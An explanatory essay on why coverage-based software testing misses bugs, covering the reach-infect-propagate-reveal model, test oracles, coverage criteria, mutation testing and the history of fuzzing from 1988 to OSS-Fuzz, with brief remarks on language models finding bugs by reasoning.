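# Why coverage-based testing misses bugs that semantic reasoning catches, in software and in AI models

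## How a test catches a bug and where it can fail

Testing software means running it on chosen inputs and checking that it behaves as it should. A bug is a mistake in the program's code, and a test catches it when the program misbehaves and the check detects the misbehavior. Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers want to measure how thorough their tests are. The usual measure is coverage, the share of a program's parts (lines, branches or paths) that the tests execute. If a function has ten lines and the tests run nine of them, its line coverage is 90%.

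A test cannot catch a mistake in code that it never runs, so low coverage can leave bugs undetected. GStreamer, the standard multimedia library of the GNOME desktop for Linux, had undergone seven years of continuous automated testing when Antonio Morales of GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. The automated tests covered only about 19% of its code, as Morales reports in GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*.

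High coverage is much harder to interpret than low coverage, because bugs also survive, sometimes for decades, in code that tests run constantly. Language models have recently found many of these bugs by reading the code and working out what it is supposed to do. People who test AI models face a similar problem: they can send a model a huge number of prompts and still miss its bad behaviour, either because no prompt triggered it or because nothing detected it when it happened.

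A person might write a few dozen tests in a day. Fuzzing runs a program on generated inputs, often hundreds or thousands a second, and watches for signs of failure. Common fuzzers use coverage to choose which inputs to build on. When an input causes a transition between two blocks of code that no earlier input caused, the fuzzer keeps that input and generates variations of it. This helps it reach parts of the program that purely random data would rarely reach.

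Besides inputs, a test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the behaviour it observes is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs and returns true or false. They allow the function to be partial, so an oracle may have no answer for some behaviour. In a hand-written test, the oracle is typically an assertion, a line stating what the result should be. A fuzzer rarely has anything so specific, because nobody has written down the right output for a billion random inputs. It usually relies on a crash oracle, which detects only crashes, hangs and memory errors.

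### Reach, infect, propagate, reveal

Testers use separate terms for three things that are often called bugs. Lecture slides from George Mason University define a fault as the mistake in the code, an error as the incorrect internal state that the fault produces, and a failure as incorrect behaviour visible from outside. A program's state is the values of its variables and its current place in the code at a given moment. Four things have to happen for a test to catch a fault.

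1. **Reach:** the test executes the faulty code.
2. **Infect:** the fault makes the program's state wrong.
3. **Propagate:** the wrong state carries through to the output.
4. **Reveal:** an oracle looks at the wrong part of the output and recognises it as wrong.

If any of these fails, the test passes and the fault stays. *FLIMs* (2025), a paper on locating faults, gives the rule as a logical "and" over the four conditions. For a randomly chosen test, that turns into a product of probabilities:

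P(catch) = P(reach) × P(infect, given reach) × P(propagate, given infect) × P(reveal, given propagate)

Coverage measures only reach, one of the four factors. Even with 100% coverage, the other three can have any value, including zero.

The reach, infect and propagate conditions go back to work by Larry Morell, Jeff Offutt and Jeffrey Voas, according to the short history that Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, give. Voas (1990), in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, a doctoral dissertation that Morell directed, set out to find the places in a program where faults can easily hide. The method became known as PIE, for propagation, infection and execution, after the title of Voas (1992), in *PIE*. It estimates a separate probability for each condition at each location in the code, and Voas, in *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric*,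 describes how:

- For execution, run the program on inputs drawn from its expected use and count how often the location runs.
- For infection, write a slightly altered version of the code at that location (a wrong variable, say, or a wrong operator), start both versions from the same state, and count how often they leave different states behind.
- For propagation, leave the code alone but change the value of one variable just after the location, perhaps to a random number between half and one and a half times the original. Let the program finish and count how often the output changes.

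The analysis needs no oracle because it compares a program with a disturbed copy of itself, without deciding which one is right. Its estimates help judge how much confidence a clean test record justifies. Where the estimates are high, a fault would probably have caused a failure by now, but where they are low, a fault could survive a great deal of random testing, so the absence of failures is weak evidence that the code is correct.

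Voas had no condition for the oracle because the method assumed a perfect one, meaning that testers had a correct output to compare with each actual output. Later researchers dropped that assumption and added "reveal" to the list. Du and colleagues credit the four-part model to Li and Offutt's *An Empirical Analysis of Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (2014), while *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) credits it to Paul Ammann and Offutt. The 2018 paper also explains that the condition was added because an oracle may check only the correct parts of a program's final state, even when most of that state is wrong.

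### A function that ran 1,910 times

Morales gives a small example of how little reach can mean. A function in a web server computes a size from two fields of an incoming request:

`size = content_length / (FRAME_SIZE * 2 - padding)`

FRAME_SIZE is a constant, 2,156, so the function divides by 4,312 minus the padding. The client sending the request chooses the padding. In Morales's example the function ran 1,910 times during fuzzing and nothing went wrong. But when the padding is exactly 4,312 the function divides by zero, and an attacker could use a request with that value to bring the server down. (Padding above 4,312 raises problems of its own, which are best left aside here.)

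All 1,910 runs reached the fault, but none infected the state. This was likely, because the padding is a 32-bit number with 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the fuzzer chose among them uniformly at random, the chance of hitting 4,312 at least once in 1,910 runs would be about 1,910 / 4,294,967,296, or 4 in 10 million. An even chance would take about 3 billion runs, or about five weeks at a thousand runs a second.

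Real fuzzers vary inputs that have already proved interesting and favour certain special values, rather than choosing uniformly. Steering by coverage doesn't help with this function, however, because a padding of 4,311 executes exactly the same code as a padding of 7. Coverage therefore gives the fuzzer no information about which inputs are closer to triggering the bug.

In the product above, reach is 1 and the last two factors are close to 1, since a server crash is hard to overlook. Only the infect condition is hard to meet, and the remedy is better inputs. Morales proposes what the article calls value coverage, in which the fuzzer treats different ranges of a variable's value like different parts of the program, so an input that produces a value in a new range counts as new coverage. The ranges can be narrow where small differences matter and wide elsewhere. Tracking every variable would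 overwhelm the fuzzer, so someone has to pick out the ones that an attacker controls and that feed into risky operations. Existing tools already do some of this. Tracing the values that a program compares with one another would miss this bug, because the function makes no comparison, but tracing the values used in divisions would help to find it.

### The same function with a wrong answer

Now suppose that a programmer hears about the crash and patches it by adding a line just before the division:

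`if (padding == FRAME_SIZE * 2) padding = 0`

Suppose too that, under the server's specification, such a request carries no usable content, so the function should return 0. (Both the patch and the specification are invented for this example.) For a request with a content length of 43,120 and a padding of 4,312, the function now returns 43,120 / 4,312 = 10. That answer is wrong but looks normal, because the function returns the same number for an ordinary request of that length with no padding.

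The patch also makes the triggering value far easier to find. It adds a branch that only a padding of 4,312 can enter, so any set of tests with full branch coverage must include that value, and a fuzzer that traces comparisons has a good chance of finding it by itself. In a set of tests with 100% coverage that includes this value, the test reaches the fault, the state becomes incorrect, and the function returns the wrong number.

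The test passes because the server hasn't crashed, hung or accessed memory it shouldn't, and a crash oracle checks only for failures like these. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because P(reveal) is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and a crash oracle is far from sound. A single assertion that the answer should be 0 would catch the bug here, but whoever writes it has to know the correct answer.

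Hand-written tests have the same weakness, as an example from Du and colleagues shows. A subscription account has a balance of 10, and charging it for one month should reduce the balance to 0 and switch the membership on. The researchers plant a fault by changing the check that switches the membership off, so that it applies when the balance is zero or below instead of only below zero. The membership is therefore switched off again immediately. The test checks that the charge went through and that the balance is 0, but it doesn't check the membership, so it passes even though the customer has paid and has no active membership.

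They then measured how common this is. Using mutation testing, they planted 43,577 small faults in ten open-source Java projects and tracked more than 1.1 million test runs that reached one of the faults. Depending on the project, the fault infected the program's state in 64.3% to 94.1% of runs. When it did, the state was still wrong at the end of the test in 84.9% to 92.6% of cases. The tests were less reliable at detecting the wrong state. In nine projects, they failed in 60.3% to 95.2% of the runs where wrong state reached them. In the tenth, jline-reader, wrong state reached the test in about 75% of runs, but only 22% of runs failed.

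Planted faults of this kind corrupt the state on most executions, whereas the web-server bug does so for one value in 4.3 billion, so the infection rates are a poor guide to bugs that have survived years of testing. The gap at the reveal step is more informative because it comes from assertions that the projects' own developers wrote. Du and colleagues estimate that if something had checked the corrupted state the existing tests produced, those tests could have caught between 18.5% and 89.4% of the planted faults they missed, depending on the project.

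### Untriggered faults and unrecognised failures

The two versions of the web-server function show two ways testing can miss a bug. The original contains an **untriggered fault**, a bug whose code ran in testing but never in the state that makes it fail. The patched version produces an **unrecognised failure**, wrong behaviour that occurred in testing but no oracle flagged.

A tester needs to know which of the two failures they face, because fixing one doesn't fix the other. A perfect oracle would have passed all 1,910 runs of the original function, because their outputs were correct. More fuzzing of the patched function would produce more wrong answers but no more reports. Barr and colleagues similarly complain that the research field had spent nearly four decades on generating inputs without getting any closer to checking the outputs.

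Sometimes the program's state goes wrong, but the error disappears before it reaches the output. A different input may make the error reach the output, or the tester can have the oracle check the internal state. A sanitizer does this for memory errors, using checks compiled into the program that visibly stop it when an otherwise silent error occurs, such as reading past the end of a buffer.

### What semantic reasoning adds

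Semantic reasoning means working out what code or behaviour is meant to do and comparing that with what it does. Human reviewers have always done it, and language models now do it too. It can help with either kind of miss.

Anyone who reads the original function and asks when the divisor could be zero can find the triggering input in seconds, without searching 4.3 billion values. Running the function on that input causes a crash, which exposes the bug. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described a real case in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found a memory bug in CGIF, a library for processing GIF images. The code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. Claude worked out from the compression algorithm how to build an input for which that isn't true. Triggering the bug takes such a specific sequence of operations that, they argue, it could have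 survived 100% line and branch coverage.

With the patched function, the triggering input is easy to find, but nothing flags the output as wrong. Someone has to read the specification and see that the answer should be 0, not 10. The same is true of logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as software behaving in conflict with the implicit rules that govern how it should work. Catching many bugs requires both a rare input and a judgement that the resulting behavior is wrong.

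Reasoning gives less reliable evidence of a bug than a crash does, because a reader can misunderstand what the code is for, and language models sometimes report bugs that don't exist. Carlini and colleagues therefore concentrated on memory corruption, which a crash or a sanitizer can confirm, whereas a program with a logic error keeps running. In that work, the model mostly supplied the inputs, and older tools did much of the checking.

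Reasoning does not make fuzzing redundant either. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared a fuzzer with a language-model system, both of which Google runs on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months the language-model system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer 37, and only a quarter of the bugs were the same. This comparison tends to understate the overlap, which was roughly 60% in separate experiments, but that still leaves many bugs that only one approach could find.

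## Coverage criteria and the missing oracle, 1968 to 1992

The theory of software testing began with doubts about whether testing could prove anything. In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed that programmers should build programs to be correct from the start, instead of checking them afterwards. He supported this in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) with a calculation about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, possible pairs. At some tens of microseconds each, multiplying them all would take more than 10,000 years, so a tester could try only a tiny sample. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

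Taken literally, that claim is too strong. If a function has few enough inputs, a tester can try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Faster hardware helps too. A processor core doing a billion multiplications a second would get through Dijkstra's list in about seven months. But the same core would need about 10²² years to multiply every pair of 64-bit integers, and most programs take much larger inputs.

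### What a conclusive test would need

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart were more hopeful. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) they proved that the right kind of test can demonstrate that a program has no errors. The proof depends on two properties of a test criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether a set of tests is good enough. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey from 1997, explain the properties roughly as follows:

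- A criterion is **reliable** for a program if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same result: either they all pass or they all fail.
- A criterion is **valid** for a program if, whenever the program has a bug, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion exposes it.

Suppose a criterion is both valid and reliable, and the program has a bug. Validity means that at least one test set satisfying the criterion fails, and reliability means that if one fails, they all do. So if a tester runs one satisfying set and it passes, the program has no bugs.

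Such a criterion is hard to find. The web-server function from the previous section shows why, if we count only the crash that happens when the padding is exactly 4,312. The criterion "any 1,910 requests" is valid, because some sets of 1,910 requests include that padding, but it isn't reliable, because most don't. "Any requests without a padding of 4,312" is reliable, because every such set passes, but it isn't valid. "Any set that includes a padding of 4,312" has both properties, but nobody would choose it without already knowing about the bug.

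According to Zhu and colleagues, William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion can be both reliable and valid in general. They also credit *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) with showing that every criterion has at least one of these properties for any given program. The second criterion above illustrates why. If a criterion isn't valid, none of its test sets exposes the bug, so they all agree, and the criterion is therefore reliable.

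Weyuker and Ostrand proposed looking for revealing subdomains, groups of inputs that the program handles either all correctly or all incorrectly, so that testing one input from each group is enough. This is a useful way to think about choosing tests, but a tester still has to guess which inputs belong in each group. Researchers then mostly gave up on conclusive tests and looked for workable approximations.

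### Four coverage criteria on one function

Coverage criteria are approximations of this kind. Each one picks out a type of program part and asks for tests that run every part of that type. *Structural Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, applies the main ones to a short function that decodes text from web addresses. In such text a plus sign stands for a space, and a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits stands for the character with that number. In simplified form, the function is:

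```
while there are characters left:
    c = the next character
    if c is '+':
        output a space
    else if c is '%':
        high = hex value of the next character
        low  = hex value of the character after that
        if high == -1 or low == -1:
            report an error
        else:
            output character number 16 * high + low
    else:
        output c
```

The hex value is −1 for anything that isn't a hexadecimal digit. The table shows inputs that satisfy each criterion.

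| Criterion | What the tests must do | Inputs that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | `adequate+test%0Dexecution%7U` |
| Branch coverage | Take every decision both ways | The same string |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show each condition changing the outcome of its decision by itself | The same string and `basic%K7` |
| Path coverage | Follow every possible route from start to finish | No finite set |

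**Statement coverage** is the weakest criterion. The three inputs `test`, `test+case%1Dadequacy` and an empty string run 17 of the 18 statements in the chapter's C version, or 94%. They miss only the statement that reports an error. A single string containing a bad code, such as `%7U`, reaches 100%.

**Branch coverage** gives the same result here because every branch contains a statement. To separate the two criteria, the chapter deletes the last line, as if the programmer had forgotten to copy ordinary characters to the output. An empty string and `+%0D+%4J` then run every remaining statement but only 7 of the 8 branches, because every character is a plus sign or part of a percent code. Full branch coverage requires an ordinary character, and its absence from the output reveals the bug.

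**MC/DC** requires, for each condition in a decision, two tests in which only that condition changes and the decision changes with it. Suppose the programmer drops a minus sign and writes `high == 1` instead of `high == -1`. The codes `%0D` and `%7U` still exercise both outcomes of the error check, and the results are still correct, because the first comparison is false for both codes with or without the minus sign. MC/DC also requires a test that makes `high == 1` true, such as `%1D`, and the program then reports an error for a valid code.

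For a decision with N conditions, N + 1 tests are enough for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), whereas testing every combination can take up to 2ᴺ. This makes MC/DC practical for complicated decisions. The aviation standard DO-178B adopted it in 1992 for the most critical airborne software. *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) describes MC/DC as the only measure besides statement and branch coverage that has caught on significantly outside research.

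### Which criterion implies which

A test set that takes every branch necessarily runs every statement, and one that follows every path takes every branch. MC/DC also implies branch coverage. Path coverage and MC/DC don't imply each other, since one concerns sequences of decisions and the other concerns the conditions within a decision:

path coverage → branch coverage → statement coverage

MC/DC → branch coverage → statement coverage

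Path coverage is appealing because some bugs appear only after a particular sequence of decisions. *Structural Testing* gives the example of a function that searches a list and moves the item it finds to the front. The move depends on which item came before the found one, but the programmer forgot to record that before the search loop. The function fails only if the item is second in the list. Searching for the first item, the third item and a missing item, and then searching an empty list, would take every branch without a failure.

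But the number of paths grows far too quickly to test them all. In the decoding function, each pass through the loop can go four ways: a plus sign, a bad code, a good code or an ordinary character. Ten passes give about a million paths (4¹⁰), and twenty give about a trillion. Because the input has no maximum length, the number of paths is infinite. Even without loops, thirty independent if-statements in a row create more than a billion paths, although two tests could take every branch, one with all the conditions true and one with all of them false.

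Researchers therefore looked for criteria between branches and paths. In the 1980s Sandra Rapps, Phyllis Frankl and Elaine Weyuker developed several that follow data through the program. Frankl and Weyuker noted that statement and branch testing can miss many common errors, and that loops usually rule out path testing. One of their criteria, all-uses, requires tests that run from each place where a variable gets a value to each place that can use that value. All-uses would catch the bug in the list search, because the variable's empty starting value reaches the code that uses it only when the item is second.

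A stronger criterion doesn't always catch more bugs, however. Suppose the programmer of the decoding function types 6 instead of 16 in the formula `16 * high + low`. The two strings in the table that satisfy MC/DC contain only one good code, `%0D`. Its first digit is zero, so the formula gives 13 either way and the tests pass. The chapter has another test set, `%3D`, `%A`, `a+b` and `test`, which satisfies branch coverage but not MC/DC. It does expose the typo, because `%3D` should give character 61, an equals sign, and gives character 31 instead. Path coverage wouldn't guarantee catching it either, because `%0D` and `%3D` follow the same path. (How well coverage predicts bug finding in practice is an empirical question, and a disputed one.)

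### Code that nobody wrote

The decoding function also has a real bug, even without a typo. If the input ends with a percent sign, or with a percent sign and one more character, the function still tries to read two digits and goes past the end of the string. The programmer left out a check for the end of the input at that point.

No criterion in the table requires an input like this. Coverage tools measure only code that exists, and a missing check has no line to run, no branch to take and no condition to vary. If the programmer had written the check, branch coverage would have required a test for it. So coverage helps least with cases the programmer never thought of, which the program is most likely to handle wrongly. The deleted last line was easier to catch because the decision leading to it was still in the code and had an untaken branch.

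Testing can miss this bug in both of the ways described in the previous section. The MC/DC strings don't trigger the fault, because both end with complete codes. The other test set contains a cut-off code, `%A`, so the function reads past the end of the string during testing. Without a sanitizer, that may cause no visible failure, because the program carries on with whatever comes next in memory.

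A sanitizer cannot detect some other omissions. *Structural Testing* gives the example of a hypothetical specification that requires the function to skip control characters, the invisible codes for things like line breaks. The function has no code for this and decodes them like any other characters. The high-coverage string contains a control character, since `%0D` is a carriage return, so the wrong behaviour occurs in a test with full branch coverage, but only someone who knows the rule would notice. The chapter recommends deriving tests from the specification first, then using coverage to see what those tests left out.

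### Planting bugs on purpose

Mutation testing measures a test set by whether it notices mistakes, instead of by which code it runs. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out the approach in 1978. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, and plants one small fault in each, such as a changed number or comparison. The tester runs the same tests on every copy. If a test distinguishes a mutant from the original, it "kills" that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed:

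mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Equivalent mutants are copies of a program that behave the same as the original on every input, so no test can kill them. No algorithm can identify all of them, so in practice people have to decide whether some mutants are equivalent.

Four mutants of the decoding function show the calculation:

- One outputs an underscore for a plus sign.
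- One has 6 in place of 16.
- One has `high == 1` in place of `high == -1`.
- One has `low < 0` in place of `low == -1`. It is equivalent to the original, because −1 is the only negative value that `low` can have.

The string `adequate+test%0Dexecution%7U` achieves full statement and branch coverage but kills only the first mutant, so its mutation score is 1 / (4 − 1), or 33%. Adding `%3D` kills the second and adding `%K7` kills the third, which raises the score to 100%.

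Small planted faults are useful stand-ins for real ones only if two assumptions hold. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so real bugs are small departures from a correct program. The coupling effect is that tests which detect simple faults usually also detect combinations of them. Groce and colleagues summarised both assumptions and found the evidence for them interesting but not completely compelling. Even if both hold, every mutant is a variation on existing code, so no mutant represents a check that nobody wrote.

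Mutation testing also measures the oracle if a mutant is killed only when one of the test's own assertions fails, because the reveal condition must then hold too. Under this definition, a surviving mutant exposed the unchecked membership in Du and colleagues' subscription example. In the definition that Zhu and colleagues give, a mutant is killed when its output differs from the original program's. The input must still reach the fault, infect the state and propagate the error to the output, but the comparison with the original serves as the oracle in place of the test's assertions.

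Even then, a high score shows only that the assertions would detect changes from the program's current behavior. Suppose a tester runs the patched web-server function, sees it return 10, and writes an assertion that the answer should be 10. That assertion would kill many mutants, although the correct answer is 0. To discover the error, the tester needs a source of correct answers other than the program.

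### Programs with no known right answer

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a 1981 survey quoted by the testing site DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism, such as a table of values, a hand calculation, a simulation result or an informal description of the requirements.

Much of the theory assumed an oracle, a mechanism for deciding whether a test passed. Goodenough and Gerhart's proof requires someone to judge each result, and Dijkstra's estimate of 10,000 years covered only the time to perform the multiplications, not to check the products. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (2011) described the oracle as still largely overlooked in foundational work on testing.

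Weyuker challenged the assumption in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). She defined a program as non-testable if no oracle exists for it or if working out the correct output would take an extraordinary amount of time, and she considered both cases normal. The first is common in scientific computing, where people often write a program because nobody knows the answer. The second includes long calculations that someone could in principle repeat by hand, and programs that print more results than anyone could verify.

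Testers of such programs must rely on partial oracles, which can reject some wrong answers without knowing the right one. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives the example of multiplying 1.465732 by 2.74312. Few people know the answer offhand, but anyone can see that 7,000,000 is wrong. They would probably accept 4.12, however, although the correct product is about 4.02.

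Even a tester who knows the expected answer can misjudge a result. The essay takes two more examples from the tester Doug Hoffman. A program that adds 2 and 2 and gets 4 passes a simple check, but if it took ten hours, something is clearly broken. A test that expects a printer to produce a page within a minute may fail even though the printer is working correctly, because another computer has just sent it a long document. Hoffman argued that nobody can list every aspect of a system's state that a test might disturb, including memory, disk and attached devices. Every oracle therefore checks only some things, and can both miss bugs and raise false alarms.

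### Where oracles come from

In their 2015 survey, Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle gets its information. Nearly half, 317, concerned **specified oracles**, which compare behaviour with a formal specification. For a function that squares its input, the specification could be output = input², which a computer could check on any number of inputs. This is the most complete kind of oracle when a good specification exists, but in industry there usually isn't one, because few practitioners write specifications at all, let alone formal ones. A specification can also be wrong, or leave out the same case the programmer forgot.

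Another 245 publications dealt with **derived oracles**, which use other evidence about how the program should behave, such as its documentation or an earlier version. Testers commonly run the same test on the old and new versions and investigate any difference. This needs no specification, but it treats the old version as correct. If the patched web-server function returned 10 last year and returns 10 today, the comparison misses the bug, and it would flag a correct repair as a possible error. Metamorphic testing, which checks relationships between outputs, and differential testing, which compares separate implementations, partly avoid this problem.

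When no automated oracle is available, a human has to judge the output, and 56 publications covered ways to manage without automation or reduce the work. People can draw on unwritten expectations, so a person testing a game can tell that an object falling upwards is wrong even if no document mentions gravity. The main limit is speed. Someone who took ten seconds over each of the 1,910 runs of the web-server function would need more than five hours, while a fuzzer doing a thousand runs a second would produce them in about two seconds. People also get tired and misread requirements.

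The remaining 76 publications covered **implicit oracles**, which detect behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as crashes, deadlocks and memory leaks. An implicit oracle can detect the division by zero in the original web-server function, but not the wrong answer from the patched version. It requires no knowledge of what a program is for, so a tester can apply the same one to thousands of programs and billions of inputs.

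## Fuzzing and the bugs that survive it, 1988 to 2026

The first fuzzing study fed programs random characters and used an implicit oracle to detect failures. The idea came from a storm, when one of the researchers logged in to a Unix workstation from home and rain on the phone line added stray characters to every command. Surprisingly, these characters crashed standard programs. Barton Miller turned the problem into a project for a graduate class in the autumn of 1988, and the original assignment is still on the University of Wisconsin website.

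Miller, Fredriksen and So reported the results in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989). They wrote a program called fuzz, which produces random characters, and another that passes those characters to interactive programs as if someone were typing. They tested 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of Unix, though they tried only one utility on one of the seven. Most inputs were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long, with or without unprintable characters.

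A program could crash, hang or succeed. Nobody checked the output, so any program that ended normally counted as a success. The sorting utility would have passed even if it had put its lines in the wrong order.

Even with such a lenient oracle, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed, depending on the system. IBM's AIX, which had gone through commercial product testing, had the lowest rate, but 12 of its 49 utilities still crashed or hung. Many programs wrote past the end of an array because they never checked its length. Others read input with `gets`, which cannot check the length. The Internet worm of 1988 had used the same routine to break into computers.

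In one failure, the input `!o%8f` crashed the C shell on one system. In that shell, `!` followed by some text repeats the last command that began with that text. When there is no such command, the shell puts the text into an error message and passes the message to a printing routine. The routine treated `%8f` as an instruction to print a number, but no number had been supplied. A mistyped request without a `%` would have run the same lines of code without harm.

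The hardware also affected which bugs the study detected. Some programs tried to read from memory address zero, which is always a mistake. A Sun workstation stopped the program immediately, which counted as a crash, but a VAX allowed the read and let the program continue, so the same bug could go unnoticed.

*Fuzz Revisited*, by Miller, Koski and colleagues, repeated the study in 1995 and found that the utilities had become noticeably more reliable but still failed at significant rates. It also simulated a computer running out of memory, and almost half the programs tested this way crashed.

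### How AFL decides what to keep

Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects a particular format, because the program rejects them at the start. American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, the fuzzer that made coverage guidance popular, gets further by building on inputs that did something new. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* describes the procedure:

1. **Seed.** Start with one or more sample inputs.
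2. **Mutate.** Pick an input and change it. AFL first flips bits in order, adds and subtracts small numbers, and inserts values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest possible integer. Later it makes several random changes at once and splices inputs together.
3. **Run.** Execute the program on the changed input, with limits on time and memory.
4. **Record.** Note which transitions between blocks of code occurred, and roughly how often.
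5. **Keep or discard.** Save the input if it caused a new transition or a clearly different number of repeats. Otherwise throw it away. Then go back to step 2.

For step 4, AFL adds a few instructions to the program when compiling it. Every block of code gets a random number, and whenever the program enters a block, the added instructions update a 64-kilobyte table, usually called the bitmap:

```
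slot = current block XOR previous block
table[slot] = table[slot] + 1
previous block = current block / 2, rounded down
```

XOR combines two numbers bit by bit and gives the same result in either order, so without the halving in the last line, going from A to B would look the same as going from B to A. Even with the halving, two different transitions sometimes share a slot. This affects about 7% of transitions in a program with 10,000 branch points and 30% in one with 50,000.

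AFL sorts the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It therefore treats a loop that runs twice instead of once as new behaviour, but not one that runs 48 times instead of 47.

The web address decoder from the previous section shows why this works. Suppose the seed is `test`. Flipping one bit turns the e into a percent sign, giving `t%st`. The function enters its percent branch for the first time, so AFL keeps the input, even though "st" isn't a valid code. Flipping one bit of that input turns the s into a 3. The first digit is now valid, so the program checks the second, which is another new transition. One more flip turns the last t into a 4, giving `t%34`, which contains a valid code.

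A four-character input has 32 bits, so each step takes at most 32 runs and all three steps take at most 96. A fuzzer without feedback would have to make all three flips at once. Only 4 of the 4,960 ways to flip three bits of `test` produce a valid code, so it would need about 1,240 runs on average. The difference grows quickly as the format gets more complicated.

AFL's documentation includes a similar comparison on a real program, GNU patch, which applies lists of edits to text files. Each fuzzer started from a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code and produced only the first four bytes of a valid edit list. Keeping inputs that reached new blocks raised the total to 855, and keeping those that caused new transitions raised it to 1,452. AFL's full method, with the counts, reached 1,765 blocks and built an edit list with four separate changes. In a second trial, which started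 from a valid edit list, the full method found one crash and the others found none.

### Making a bad memory access visible

AFL also deletes bytes. If it removes the last character of `t%3t`, the result is `t%3`, which ends in an incomplete code. In C, a zero byte marks the end of a string. The decoding function processes that byte as the missing second digit and keeps reading past the end. Without a sanitizer, AFL would usually record the run as normal.

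AddressSanitizer, a tool from Google, turns this into a crash. As Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012), in *AddressSanitizer*, explain, it keeps a record called shadow memory, with one byte for every eight bytes that the program uses. A shadow byte of 0 means the program may use all eight. A number k from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first k, and a negative number means it may use none. Before each small read or write, the compiled program looks up k and stops if

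k ≠ 0 and (position within the group of eight + number of bytes accessed) > k

Suppose the string `t%3` and its zero byte occupy a block of exactly four bytes, so k is 4. Positions count from 0, so reading the zero byte gives 3 + 1 = 4, which is allowed. Reading the next byte gives 4 + 1 = 5, which is more than 4, so the program stops and reports the exact line.

AddressSanitizer also surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone, which lets it catch code that reads or writes just past either end. When the program releases a block, the tool marks it as forbidden and delays its reuse, which exposes code that keeps using memory after releasing it. These checks make programs 73% slower on average and multiply their memory use by 3.4. By the time of the paper, the tool had found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser.

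It can still miss memory errors. An access far past the end of its own block may skip the forbidden zone and land in another valid block. A program may also use freed memory after a new block has taken its place. In both cases the shadow memory marks the accessed address as valid.

The most famous bug of this type is Heartbleed, which researchers found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. OpenSSL let a client check that a connection was alive by sending some text and asking for it back. In a simplified example from ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files*, a client asks the server to return the four characters "bird". An attacker could ask for 500 characters instead, and the server would fill in the rest from nearby memory, which might hold passwords or encryption keys.

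An ordinary test would have missed Heartbleed because it would have asked for the right number of characters. A fuzzer might try the wrong number, but the server would answer normally and keep running, so catching the bug also required a better oracle. In April 2015, *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Böck, 2015) showed that AFL and AddressSanitizer together were enough. The bug had been public for a year by then, but both tools were general-purpose and the setup didn't use any details of the bug. According to Wheeler (2015), it took only six hours to run.

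### OSS-Fuzz and the price of the next bug

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to run fuzzers and sanitizers continuously on important open-source software. To join, a project needs a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the code under test. After five months, the service was fuzzing 47 projects with 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them possible security vulnerabilities, according to Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) in *OSS-Fuzz*. By May 2025, OSS-Fuzz had helped projects find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs, according to Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026) in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*.

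The bugs OSS-Fuzz finds reflect the oracles it uses. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues sorted 23,907 of them by type. About 52% mainly made a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Another 23% were signs of faulty logic that a tool can recognise without knowing what the program is for, such as a division by zero, a number too big for its variable, or a failed assertion. About 14% were unsafe reads of memory, and 2% were writes past the end of a buffer. Chang and colleagues mention that fuzzing also caught a wrong answer, caused by a mistake in how OpenSSL's arithmetic carried digits, but such finds are unusual.

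Ding and Le Goues also found that one bug can keep a fuzzer from finding others. If a program crashes on nearly every input, the fuzzer seldom reaches the code after the crash. OSS-Fuzz labelled 11% of the bugs it checked for this problem as "fuzz blockers".

Adding machines also has diminishing returns. In 2020, Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk described how the computing power needed to find more vulnerabilities grows exponentially. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer can find the same bugs in half the time. But finding one additional bug in the same time may require doubling the machines, and the bug after that may require doubling them again. At that rate, ten additional bugs would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many machines.

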